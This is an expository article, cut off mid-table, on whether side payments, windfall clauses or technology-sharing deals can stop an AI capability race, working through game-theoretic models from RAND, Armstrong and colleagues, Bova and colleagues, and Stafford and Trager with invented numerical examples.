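# Whether side payments or sharing deals can prevent an AI capability race

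## What a side payment would have to change

In an AI capability race, companies or governments each speed up AI development, sacrificing some safety, because being first is worth more than being second. A side payment is anything of value, such as money, technical knowledge or access to finished systems, that one competitor gives another in return for restraint. A race may raise the risk of a disaster that would hurt every contestant, including the winner. If so, the contestants have something to gain by reducing that risk together, and one of them might use a side payment to get a rival to slow down or stay out.

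Researchers disagree about whether side payments or sharing deals can prevent a race. Some would commit the winner in advance to share its gains. Others would have the leader (the competitor whose AI is more advanced) give technology to the laggard (the one behind) as payment. A third group holds that the shared danger is reason enough for restraint, without any payment. Sceptics expect every such bargain to break, largely because much of the winner's gain is power and security. A small model of the race makes the disagreement easier to follow by showing which quantities a payment has to change, and by how much.

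### The contestants and the prize

American companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the episode and identifies the obstacle that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. Public agreement does not remove that obstacle, because a firm can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone.

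Governments are in much the same position. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as competitors for global leadership in AI, with the United States restricting China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports President Trump's warning that international governance of AI could hold the United States back in its race with China. The same article says both governments are concerned about attacks on infrastructure, help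 with building biological weapons, and AI agents that slip out of control.

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) list what the winner gets as influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. Some of this is money, and they cite estimates for AI of up to 17.1 to 25.6 trillion dollars a year worldwide. The rest, including security, is not monetary. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure as its rival's systems improve, even if its own do not get worse.

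### The race as a game

Abraham and colleagues model a contest between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can replace human thinking in nearly all work of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice, and exactly one of them will develop AGI.

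The winner receives a payoff *A*. The loser receives *B*, which is above zero because the loser can still adopt the technology once it exists. The difference, *A* − *B*, is the first-mover advantage. If both countries choose the same pace, each wins with probability one half. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control over the AI, or instability between great powers.

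Now take one country's decision and suppose first that its rival keeps to the baseline pace. Holding back as well is worth $0.5A + 0.5B$. Accelerating is worth $(1-x)A + xB - c$. Subtracting one from the other, the gain from accelerating is

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c.$$

If the rival accelerates, this country bears the cost *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so *c* doesn't affect its choice. It then gains $(0.5 - x)(A - B)$ by accelerating, which is positive for any first-mover advantage. Racing is therefore always the best reply to racing, but whether restraint is the best reply to restraint depends on the parameter values.

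When $(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing because it would spare each of them *c*. When the inequality is reversed, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by departing from it alone, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a game of this shape a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other holds back and races only if it expects the other to race.

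Writers disagree about which of these games the real contest resembles. Katzke and Futerman argue for the trust dilemma. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, accepts the prisoner's dilemma as a description of a nuclear arms race but disputes it for AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and reaches a worse equilibrium, in which each sabotages the other. The disagreement matters a lot for side payments. In a trust dilemma, the incentives already favour restraint if each side believes the other will hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they never do, so a payment would have to change the incentives themselves.

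### Adding a transfer

The RAND model has no payments between the countries, but they are easy to add. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The winner gets 100 and the loser 20, the shared cost is 10, and a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of beating an accelerating one. Each cell gives the row country's expected payoff and then the column country's.

| | Other holds back | Other races |
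|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Race | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If the other country holds back, a country gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. If the other country races, it gets 50 by racing and 34 by holding back. The condition gives the same result, since 0.2 × 80 is 16, which is more than 10. So both countries race and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by both holding back.

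Suppose that before the race both countries promise, bindingly, that whoever wins will hand the loser an amount *T*. The winner's payoff falls by *T* and the loser's rises by *T*, so the gap between them narrows by 2*T*. Racing stops being dominant once

$$0.2 \times (80 - 2T) < 10,$$

which holds for any *T* above 15. With a transfer of 20, for instance, a country that races alone can expect 58, and one that holds back alongside its rival can expect 60.

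That calculation assumes that the winner can hand over whatever part of its 100 the deal requires. If most of the 100 is military power or status, and the winner can hand over only 10, the gap shrinks from 80 to 60. The left side of the inequality is then 12, and racing still dominates. In this model, a payment that is too small produces no restraint, rather than a proportionate amount, because each country compares two options and the payment hasn't changed their ranking.

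A second problem remains even when the transfer is sufficient, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium. With *T* at 20, a country whose rival races gets 42 if it holds back and 50 if it races too. Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium only when *T* reaches 40, where winner and loser are equally well off and neither country has a reason to race. Between 15 and 40, the transfer turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each country still needs assurance about the other before it slows down. Using a model without payments, Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that even where incentives favour cooperation, the two sides need ways to share information and to verify that each is keeping its commitment.

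(The persistence of mutual racing owes something to how the model treats danger. One racer brings the full cost *c*, so a country cannot make itself any safer by holding back alone. Fudenberg and Koh let the danger grow with the distance by which the most advanced firm has outrun safety research. A leader who pauses does reduce the risk in their game, and at high enough risk mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.)

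A payment can also depend on conduct instead of on who wins. Suppose each country promises to pay the other 17 if the other holds back. If both hold back, the payments cancel and each has 60. A country that races alone still owes its cautious rival 17, which leaves the racer with 49 and the rival with 51. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the other country does. On paper, this solves the problem completely, but it works only if someone can establish which country is accelerating and if a country in the middle of a race will pay 17 to the rival it is racing against.

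A payment that the rival keeps whatever it does will not work, because it adds the same amount to every outcome open to the rival and so does not change its choice.

A further problem arises when one country is clearly ahead. In the symmetric model, each country is as likely to receive a promised transfer as to pay it, so the promise costs neither of them anything in expectation. But a leader that expects to win four times in five gives up 12 in expectation by promising a transfer of 20, and avoiding the race saves it only 10, so it would refuse. A transfer of 16 would cost it 9.6, which it could just accept, and would still be enough to end the dilemma if acceleration shifted the odds by the same 20 percentage points as before. There may therefore be only a narrow range of transfers that are large enough to change behaviour and small enough for the leader to accept.

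### Why economists expect a bargain

Rivals should find such a deal if one exists, according to a well-known argument. In the invented race, each country loses 10 when both race, for a total of 20. If they can see that loss, and can negotiate and enforce a contract at no cost, they should agree to avoid it and argue only about how to split the savings.

The reasoning goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which uses the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's field. If a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops, the farmer will pay the rancher up to $3 to keep only two. The rancher then keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. Whether the law makes the rancher liable for the damage affects who pays whom, but not the size of the herd.

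Coase was explicit that this depends on the parties knowing who holds which rights before they trade them. They must also find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it, and he thought the cost of these steps often prevents bargains that would otherwise go through. Two governments in an AI race have no agreed right to develop AI or to be free of the danger from someone else's, and no court has authority over them both. If one government will later have reason to break its promise, and its rival knows this, the rival may refuse to make a deal today. This is the commitment problem. Coase also noticed that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to extract a bigger payment, but he dismissed this as a preliminary with no lasting effect. Dismissing it seems less safe with AI, because a government that builds a more capable system to get a bigger payment cannot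 easily un-invent it after the money arrives.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that enforceable contracts and free negotiation need not produce an efficient outcome. They studied games in which players first make binding, public offers of the form "if you do this, I will pay you that", and then play. Their leading example is a prisoner's dilemma over contributions to a public good, in which both players get 2 if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If each promises the other 2 for contributing, mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium. But if one player makes that promise, the other does better with a different offer, which leads the first to contribute alone and gives the second almost 3. Each player uses offers to shift the outcome in its own favour, and no equilibrium of the two-stage game is efficient.

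The equivalent move in an AI race is to pay the rival to hold back while racing on oneself. With the invented numbers, the buyer would do worse this way than under mutual restraint. The rival would need 16 to accept 34 instead of 50, which leaves the buyer with 50 rather than 60. But this assumes that a single racer is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the things a later model might change. If a lone racer brings a cost of only 2, the rival needs only 8 and the buyer keeps 66, more than mutual restraint offers. A leader who thinks the danger comes mainly from having competitors, and not from its own speed, would therefore prefer to pay the rival and keep racing, even though the two sides together would be better off if both held back.

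*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proposes a repair in which players pledge payments in small increments over many rounds, with a cap on each round. The process continues only while everyone agrees. If one player deviates, the others stop and switch to an outcome that is worse for that player. No single pledge is large enough to change the game drastically, so no player gains by cheating. Outside some degenerate cases, the players can reach any division of the greatest possible total that leaves each of them better off than before. The paper compares the procedure to step-by-step disarmament, but the procedure still assumes that pledges are binding.

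Laboratory evidence suggests that it matters whether an offer is binding, and that even then the payoffs don't fully determine whether people accept it. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-payments and the costs of conflict*, let one player offer another a payment to settle before a costly contest. Binding offers reduced the number of conflicts, but 30 percent of responders rejected them, although the theory predicted that they would accept even settlements strongly favouring the proposer. In a separate experiment on political bargains, *The Political Coase Theorem* reports better outcomes for the group when the players had more ways to commit themselves. The stakes in these experiments were small, so the results bear more on the logic of the argument than on the behaviour of a government that believes its survival is at risk.

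### Kinds of deal

Proposals for AI differ in what changes hands, and each kind acts on a different part of the model.

- A lump sum is a single payment for holding back. It affects the recipient's choice only if the recipient must return it, or never receives it, on accelerating.
- A stream of payments continues for as long as the recipient holds back.
- A share of the winnings is the transfer *T* of the example. It comes due only after someone has won, and it works by narrowing *A* − *B*.
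- Payment in technology means that the leader hands over some of its technical knowledge. This can raise what the laggard has if it loses, but it may also improve the laggard's chances if the race resumes.
- Access to systems lets the laggard use the leader's AI without owning it or knowing how to build it. It raises *B* directly.
- A joint project replaces the rival programmes with a common one, so that no participant is simply the loser.

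A stream of payments that stops when the recipient accelerates can sustain restraint cheaply while AGI is far off, but becomes expensive once both sides think it is close. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it through many rounds, collecting smaller benefits from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if holding back together yields more per round than racing alone does, by at least $(1-p)/p$ times the net gain from racing in the one-shot game. Payments can supply this advantage. With the net gain of 6 from the invented example, the advantage must be about 0.67 per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, 6 if the chance is 50 percent, and 18 if it is 75 percent.

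Coase observed that a firm is an alternative to a string of contracts. A single owner of adjoining properties, for example, can decide how to use them without bargaining with anyone. Partners in a joint AI project would likewise stop paying each other for restraint. They would still have to agree on who directs the project and who controls the system it builds, and control is a large part of what they would have been racing for.

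## The case for sharing the winner's gains

Under a sharing deal, the contestants keep competing, whereas a joint project would end the race by merging them. They agree in advance that whoever wins will pass on much of the gain. If losing is nearly as good as winning, nobody has much reason to skip a safety test to finish first.

A deal to share the winner's gains has two practical advantages over paying a rival to hold back. First, nobody has to check throughout the race that the rival is holding back, because the payment depends only on who won and how much. Second, competitors don't have to raise the money during the race, when they would rather spend it on chips and researchers, because the winner pays from its gains afterward.

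### Why a smaller gap means a safer winner

The formal argument starts from a model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between zero and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise works as intended.

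A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, but it covers everything a team loses by coming second, including money. In the previous section's invented example, the winner got 100 and the loser 20, so enmity is 0.8 if a disaster would leave everyone with nothing. If the winner transfers 20 to the loser, the payoffs become 80 and 40, and enmity falls to 0.5.

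Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so trimming gains it ε*es*/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

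$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety.

Disaster is harder to prevent when more teams compete. With five teams and the same μ, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 only lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. Full safety requires an enmity of 0.2 or less, which means every loser must end up with at least 80 percent of what the winner has.

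The calculation changes when everyone knows everyone's capability. Let Δ be the leader's capability minus the runner-up's. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *es* is no larger than Δ, and the leader can afford a safety level of

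$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. A leader with an edge of 0.3 can afford a safety level of only 0.375 if enmity is 0.8. At 0.5 it can afford 0.6, and at 0.3 it can take every precaution and still win. The enmity in this inequality is the runner-up's. What makes the leader cut corners is how badly the team behind it wants to avoid losing, which is a reason for a leader to care about how its rival would fare in defeat.

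For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

Reading down each column, the chance of disaster falls until it reaches zero. This is more encouraging for side payments than the RAND model, in which a country chooses between two speeds and a transfer that is too small changes nothing. Here safety can vary by degrees, and in most cases even a modest transfer increases it. Which model is more realistic probably depends on the decision. A company can adjust how many weeks it tests a model, whereas a government deciding whether to launch a crash programme faces something closer to a yes-or-no choice.

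The table also shows that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. This is a problem for anyone who wants to negotiate, because the talks and inspections that go with a deal would tend to inform the teams. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. To lower enmity, they suggest building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims, but they don't discuss dividing the profits.

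### A promise to give the winnings away

Profit sharing entered the model through the windfall clause, an AI developer's promise to give away a set share of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed the clause in 2020 to distribute AI's gains more fairly, and they meant the money for good causes, not for the losers of the race. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked how such a promise would affect safety.

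They add two quantities. One is the pledged share τ of the prize. The other, donation enmity, measures how much a firm dislikes seeing the money go to the chosen causes. Call it *d*. If *d* is 0, a firm likes the donations as much as keeping the profits, and if *d* is 1, it thinks them as bad as a disaster. The winner now gets

$$\big[(1-\tau) + \tau(1-d)\big]\,s$$

and each loser gets

$$\big[(1-\tau)(1-e) + \tau(1-d)\big]\,s.$$

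The donated part, τ(1 − *d*), is the same in both lines. A firm that cares about curing malaria gets the same satisfaction from the cure whether it or its rival paid for it. Only the part that the winner keeps still divides winner from loser, and so the firms behave as if their enmity were

$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}\,e.$$

If enmity is 0.8 and the causes are fairly popular, with *d* at 0.2, pledging half the prize lowers the firms' effective enmity to 0.44. In the two-team contest with public capabilities, the chance of disaster then drops from 59 to 38 percent. A full pledge brings effective enmity to zero, because no one has anything left to win. If *d* is 1, however, the fraction equals 1, and the clause has no effect on safety and only destroys part of the prize for both winner and loser.

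Whether firms would sign depends on what they know at the time. Bova and colleagues first examine a clause that firms consider before a leader has emerged. Their typical contest has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, and the firms expect their capabilities to become public later. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is about 23 percent, and each firm's expected payoff is about 0.58. If the firms pledge the entire prize, the danger vanishes and each is certain to receive 1 − *d*, so each gains by signing as long as *d* is below roughly 0.4.

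That limit rises as the race gets more dangerous, since firms then lose less by giving up the prize. With five firms instead of two, the expected payoff without a clause is about 0.33 under the formula, so firms would sign a full pledge with *d* as high as 0.67, which is above their enmity of 0.5. At that level, they would be promising the money to causes they like less than a rival's victory, because the promise makes it much more likely that someone survives to benefit from the prize.

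Firms might still decline to sign, hoping that others will sign and make the race safer for everyone. To prevent this, the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, an arrangement known as an assurance contract. No firm can then stay out and keep the benefit, so each need only decide whether it prefers that all firms sign or that none do.

A firm that thinks a windfall unlikely gives up little of its expected income by accepting the clause, which supporters cite as another reason to join. But an unlikely windfall also reduces the expected benefit of a safer race in the same proportion, so in the model the probability of a windfall does not affect whether a firm should join.

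### When one firm learns that it is ahead

A late clause is one that firms negotiate after they know each other's capabilities. Losers will accept any clause that the leader accepts, so the outcome depends on whether the leader gains from signing. A leader that can reach a safety level of only 0.6 without a clause has a strong reason to sign. If *d*, its dislike of the causes the clause would fund, is 0.4, it does best to pledge about 53 percent of the prize. This pledge is just enough to reduce the runner-up's incentive to race so that the leader can take full precautions, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.79. If *d* is above 0.625, no clause benefits the leader. A leader so far ahead that it can already take full precautions would only lose part of its winnings by signing.

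Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed an early clause would have no incentive to leave once they learned their positions in the race. They write that the leader might want a weaker clause but would still prefer the original to none.

The paper's own conditions don't support this. In the typical contest, the gap between the two firms is wide enough for the leader to be fully safe without a clause in about 56 percent of cases. In all of those cases, any clause that gives money to causes the leader values less than its own profits leaves it worse off. If the early clause was a full pledge and *d* is 0.4, the leader would be better off without it in about 72 percent of cases. The paper reaches its more hopeful conclusion by comparing how much firms can dislike donating and still accept an early clause or a late one. But it uses the late clause that suits the leader best, which usually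 pledges far less than everything, so a leader that would accept that clause could still want to escape the one it had already signed.

Signing a windfall clause early looks attractive because nobody yet knows who will pay, but the eventual leader may regret it for the same reason. Something other than self-interest must then hold the leader to the clause. Bova and colleagues assume in their calculations that the winner pays, though they recognise part of the difficulty, repeating a worry from the original proposal that a firm with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

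The other large assumption is that the prize can be divided and that one kind of value can stand in for another. Bova and colleagues mention market share and economic power as things the prize might include, but it is hard to see how a winner could donate military superiority to good causes. If only 30 percent of the prize is money and the winner keeps the rest whatever it has promised, the pledge can never exceed 0.3. With enmity at 0.8 and *d* at 0.2, even the largest possible pledge lowers effective enmity only to about 0.6, and the chance of disaster in the two-team contest falls from 59 to 48 percent. That reduction may still be worth having, but the estimate is generous because it assumes that a loser minds each unit of the winner's money as much as each unit of its power.

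Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity to 1, so their model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The model also assumes that a disaster destroys the prize for everybody and that a firm can't earn a windfall without risking a disaster. A leader that believed it could win safely, or that a disaster would mostly hurt others, would have less reason to share.

### When each side writes its own offer

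A windfall clause is a single text that either all the firms accept or none do. This avoids a problem that Jackson and Wilkie found with separate binding offers, where each player can rewrite its own offer to tilt the outcome in its favour.

*Alternate contracts for side payments* examines two players who take turns making binding offers, whereas in Jackson and Wilkie's model they make them simultaneously. The study finds that taking turns leads to more efficiency, though only of a certain type. For AI competitors, a common agreement therefore seems safer than an exchange of separate promises, even if a court would enforce each promise.

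A competitor can also reward good conduct during the race without sharing the prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race of many rounds. In each round, a team either spends money and time on precautions or skips them and moves faster, at the risk of losing everything it has gained. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well, so the model predicts which habits spread through an industry over time, whereas Armstrong and colleagues ask what a rational team would choose.

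When the final prize is large, the outcome depends on how risky and how fast the careless teams are. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, everyone is better off with safe development once the risk to a careless team is above 50 percent. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when that risk is above about 83 percent. Between those two figures, carelessness takes over even though it leaves the teams worse off. Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many repeated games, makes no difference here.

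Han and colleagues then let safe teams reward or sanction other teams, though doing either slows the team that does it. A safe team can reward another safe team by helping it along, for instance with knowledge or staff. It can slow a careless team by refusing to collaborate with it or by reporting it to the authorities. In several scenarios, rewards keep development safe and also make it faster. Sanctions can slow careless teams, but they can also hold back innovation. In one extreme case, a sanction makes both teams lose at least as much speed as the careless team has. Safe behaviour then prevails throughout the range where carelessness would otherwise have won, but when a team that sanctions meets a careless team, neither ever reaches the goal.

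These results suggest that generosity between competitors can replace some enforcement, but they apply only partly to a catastrophic race. In this model, the disaster harms the team that took the risk. When the danger is to everyone, a careless team bears only a fraction of the harm it causes, so it has less reason to become more careful. Such rewards also require each team to see how its rival behaved in the previous round, so they lack the main practical advantage of sharing the prize.

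### From models to proposals

Firms that sign the windfall clause promise money to the world without asking for anything specific in return. Each firm benefits because the others' commitments make the race safer. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI went further in one respect by promising to leave the race under certain conditions. It was concerned that a late race towards AGI could leave no time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

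In the race model's terms, OpenAI was declaring an enmity of about zero towards a certain kind of rival and offering to help it. If OpenAI had been the runner-up and the leader had believed this, the leader could have taken every precaution without fear of being overtaken. OpenAI asked for no payment, only that the rival share its values and take safety seriously. That condition was also the weak point, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified and how close the rival was, when OpenAI had the most to lose by saying yes.

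It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's newly adopted principles no longer included it. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that named five core principles as the guide to its work, with "democratization" first. Late that month, the Charter's own page still carried the promise. According to Euronews, Sam Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that no one holds the ring. This is still an argument for sharing the gains, but sharing AI broadly with the public doesn't commit OpenAI to stand aside for anyone, so it gives a rival less reason to slow down than the old promise did.

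Proposals for governments make the exchange more explicit. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to a common safety standard and help keep non-members from acquiring dangerous systems. In return, the countries that stand to gain most from AI would share the benefits with the rest. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to AI systems, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training for local experts, and cash. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

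Unlike a windfall clause, this arrangement lets the leaders withdraw a benefit if the recipient misbehaves, but some benefits are easier to withdraw than others. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might defect and keep shared chips or model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI system. Access to a system that runs in the leader's own data centres is therefore safer to offer than a copy of the system.

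The plan is less clear about China, the main rival. Its benefits go chiefly to poorer countries that aren't close to leading the race. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should extend beyond democracies, but notes that the scheme would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside. Without China, Chips for Peace could keep new contestants from entering the race but wouldn't end the existing one between the United States and China.

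*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveys benefit sharing more broadly, and much of it has little to do with racing. Some advocates want to speed up economic growth in poorer countries, and others want those countries to be able to develop their own AI. But the leading states may also have strategic reasons to share. In a summary of the report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis list among these reasons the hope of calming competition by reducing the perceived costs of "losing" an AI race. This is the argument from enmity, and it usefully adds that what matters is how bad a rival believes losing would be.

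The report distinguishes three things that a leader could share, each suited to different rivals. A recipient can spend money as it likes, but money does little for a country worried about depending on foreign technology. Access to finished AI systems may be easier to arrange, but it can deepen that dependence, and Dennis and colleagues caution that powerful states could use it for coercion. A government that expects its supplier to cut it off in a crisis will not see access as much compensation for losing the race. Sharing the inputs to AI development, such as chips, data and know-how, would best address the worry about dependence, but it also spreads dangerous capabilities and helps the recipient compete.

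This last effect matters in the race model because, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, and handing over inputs reduces both. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 and faces an enmity of 0.8 has a safety level of 0.375. If handing over inputs halves the lead to 0.15, enmity has to fall to 0.4 to keep safety unchanged.

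## The case for paying rivals in technology instead of money

A leader can share technology without shrinking its lead if it hands over old knowledge only as fast as it gains new knowledge. Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that they marked as preliminary. The laggard gives up research towards the most powerful AI, and in return the leader steadily shares its older discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the idea borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

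Under this bargain, the laggard receives everything before the race ends. Unlike a windfall clause, the bargain therefore does not rely on the winner to keep a promise after it has won. But what the laggard receives during the race must be enough to make up for losing it.

### A race with an unknown finish line

Two states play over an unlimited number of rounds. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts *G* units ahead. In each round, a state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. If it does, it has a probability ν of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It also causes an accident with probability ϕ.

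An accident lowers both states' payoffs by λ, whichever of them caused it. Stafford and Trager call this a "failure", a term that covers design flaws, misuse, and systems that destabilise relations between nuclear powers. Their example is the 2010 "Flash Crash", when trading algorithms set off a wave of selling that briefly wiped out over a trillion dollars of wealth.

Transformative AI is a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. It occurs at some level of knowledge, but neither state knows which. Each discovery beyond the leader's existing knowledge has the same probability θ of being the breakthrough, however many discoveries came before it. The breakthrough ends the race, and in every later round the winner gains τ and the other state loses κ.

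Each unit of knowledge also produces a benefit of α per round during the race. The leader gets all of it if only the leader has that unit, and each state gets α/2 if both have it. Giving one unit to the laggard therefore reduces the leader's benefit by α/2 in every future round and raises the laggard's by the same amount. Both states value a payoff one round later at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

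At the end of each round, the leader chooses how much knowledge to share, from none to enough to close the gap. The shared knowledge poses no accident risk to the laggard because the leader has already tested it.

### The bargain and its punishment

Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it keeps the breakthrough for itself and gives the laggard one older unit of technology, so the gap stays at *G*.

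If the leader withholds a unit it owes, or the laggard does any research, both states permanently return to their uncooperative behaviour. They usually race until one reaches transformative AI, though a state that has fallen too far behind may drop out. Game theorists call this kind of permanent punishment a grim trigger. No court has to enforce it, because racing is each state's best reply once it expects the other to race.

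The leader is guaranteed to finish first and no longer suffers from the laggard's accidents. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research. If both would otherwise have raced, the expected number of accidents per round falls by half.

However, the leader still does research in every round, as it would have in a race, so the agreement removes a competitor without giving anyone more time to make AI safe. Stafford and Trager expect that a leader without a competitor would feel less pressure to cut corners, but their model doesn't include spending on safety. The bargain therefore addresses the danger of having two racers better than it addresses the danger of rapid progress at the frontier.

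### Why the gap can be too small or too large

It seems natural to expect that a race is easiest to avoid when one side is far ahead. In the model this depends on α, the benefit of ordinary advances. A laggard with no realistic chance of winning does research only for the sake of those advances. It continues if their expected value exceeds the cost of research and of its own accidents:

$$\nu\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\frac{\alpha}{2} > 1 + \lambda\phi.$$

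In Stafford and Trager's main numerical case, δ is 0.95, ν is 0.4, and λϕ, the expected harm from one researcher's accidents per round, is 0.25. The condition then holds when α is above about 0.33. If α is lower, a sufficiently distant laggard drops out without any payment. Similarly, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a state that learns it is far behind may cede the prize, which lowers the risk for everyone.

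If α is higher, the distant laggard keeps researching unless it gets something for stopping. The leader has almost no fear of losing, but it may still share to avoid the laggard's accidents. If it withholds one unit, it keeps α/2 per round but provokes a race, exposing itself to accidents that reduce its payoff by λϕ per round. These amounts are equal at an α of 0.5 in this case, so between 0.33 and 0.5 the leader will share with a laggard however far behind it is. Stafford and Trager use the term "Hopeless Laggard effect" for all cases in which a large enough gap prevents a race, with or without sharing.

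Above 0.5, the leader will share its discoveries only if the laggard is close enough to be a real threat, and the laggard will accept only if it is far enough behind that it would rather take the deal than try to win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They illustrate it with an α of 0.9, a 10 percent chance that a discovery at the frontier is the breakthrough, a τ of 1 and a κ of 4.

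The laggard's expected payoff from accepting, *V*, does not depend on the gap. Leaving aside the income from knowledge it already has, *V* satisfies

$$V = -\lambda\phi + \nu\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left[(1-\theta)\frac{\alpha}{2} - \theta\kappa\right] + \delta(1-\nu\theta)V.$$

The first term is the loss from the leader's accidents. The brackets contain the unit of knowledge that the laggard receives after an ordinary discovery and the loss it suffers if the discovery is the breakthrough. The last term is the value of continuing if the race has not ended. With these numbers, *V* is about −2.4, so the laggard expects to be worse off than it is today. It accepts only if racing would be even worse.

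The leader is most tempted to break the deal just after a discovery, when a payment is due. The model's payoffs give these values at different gaps:

| Gap | Laggard accepts | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
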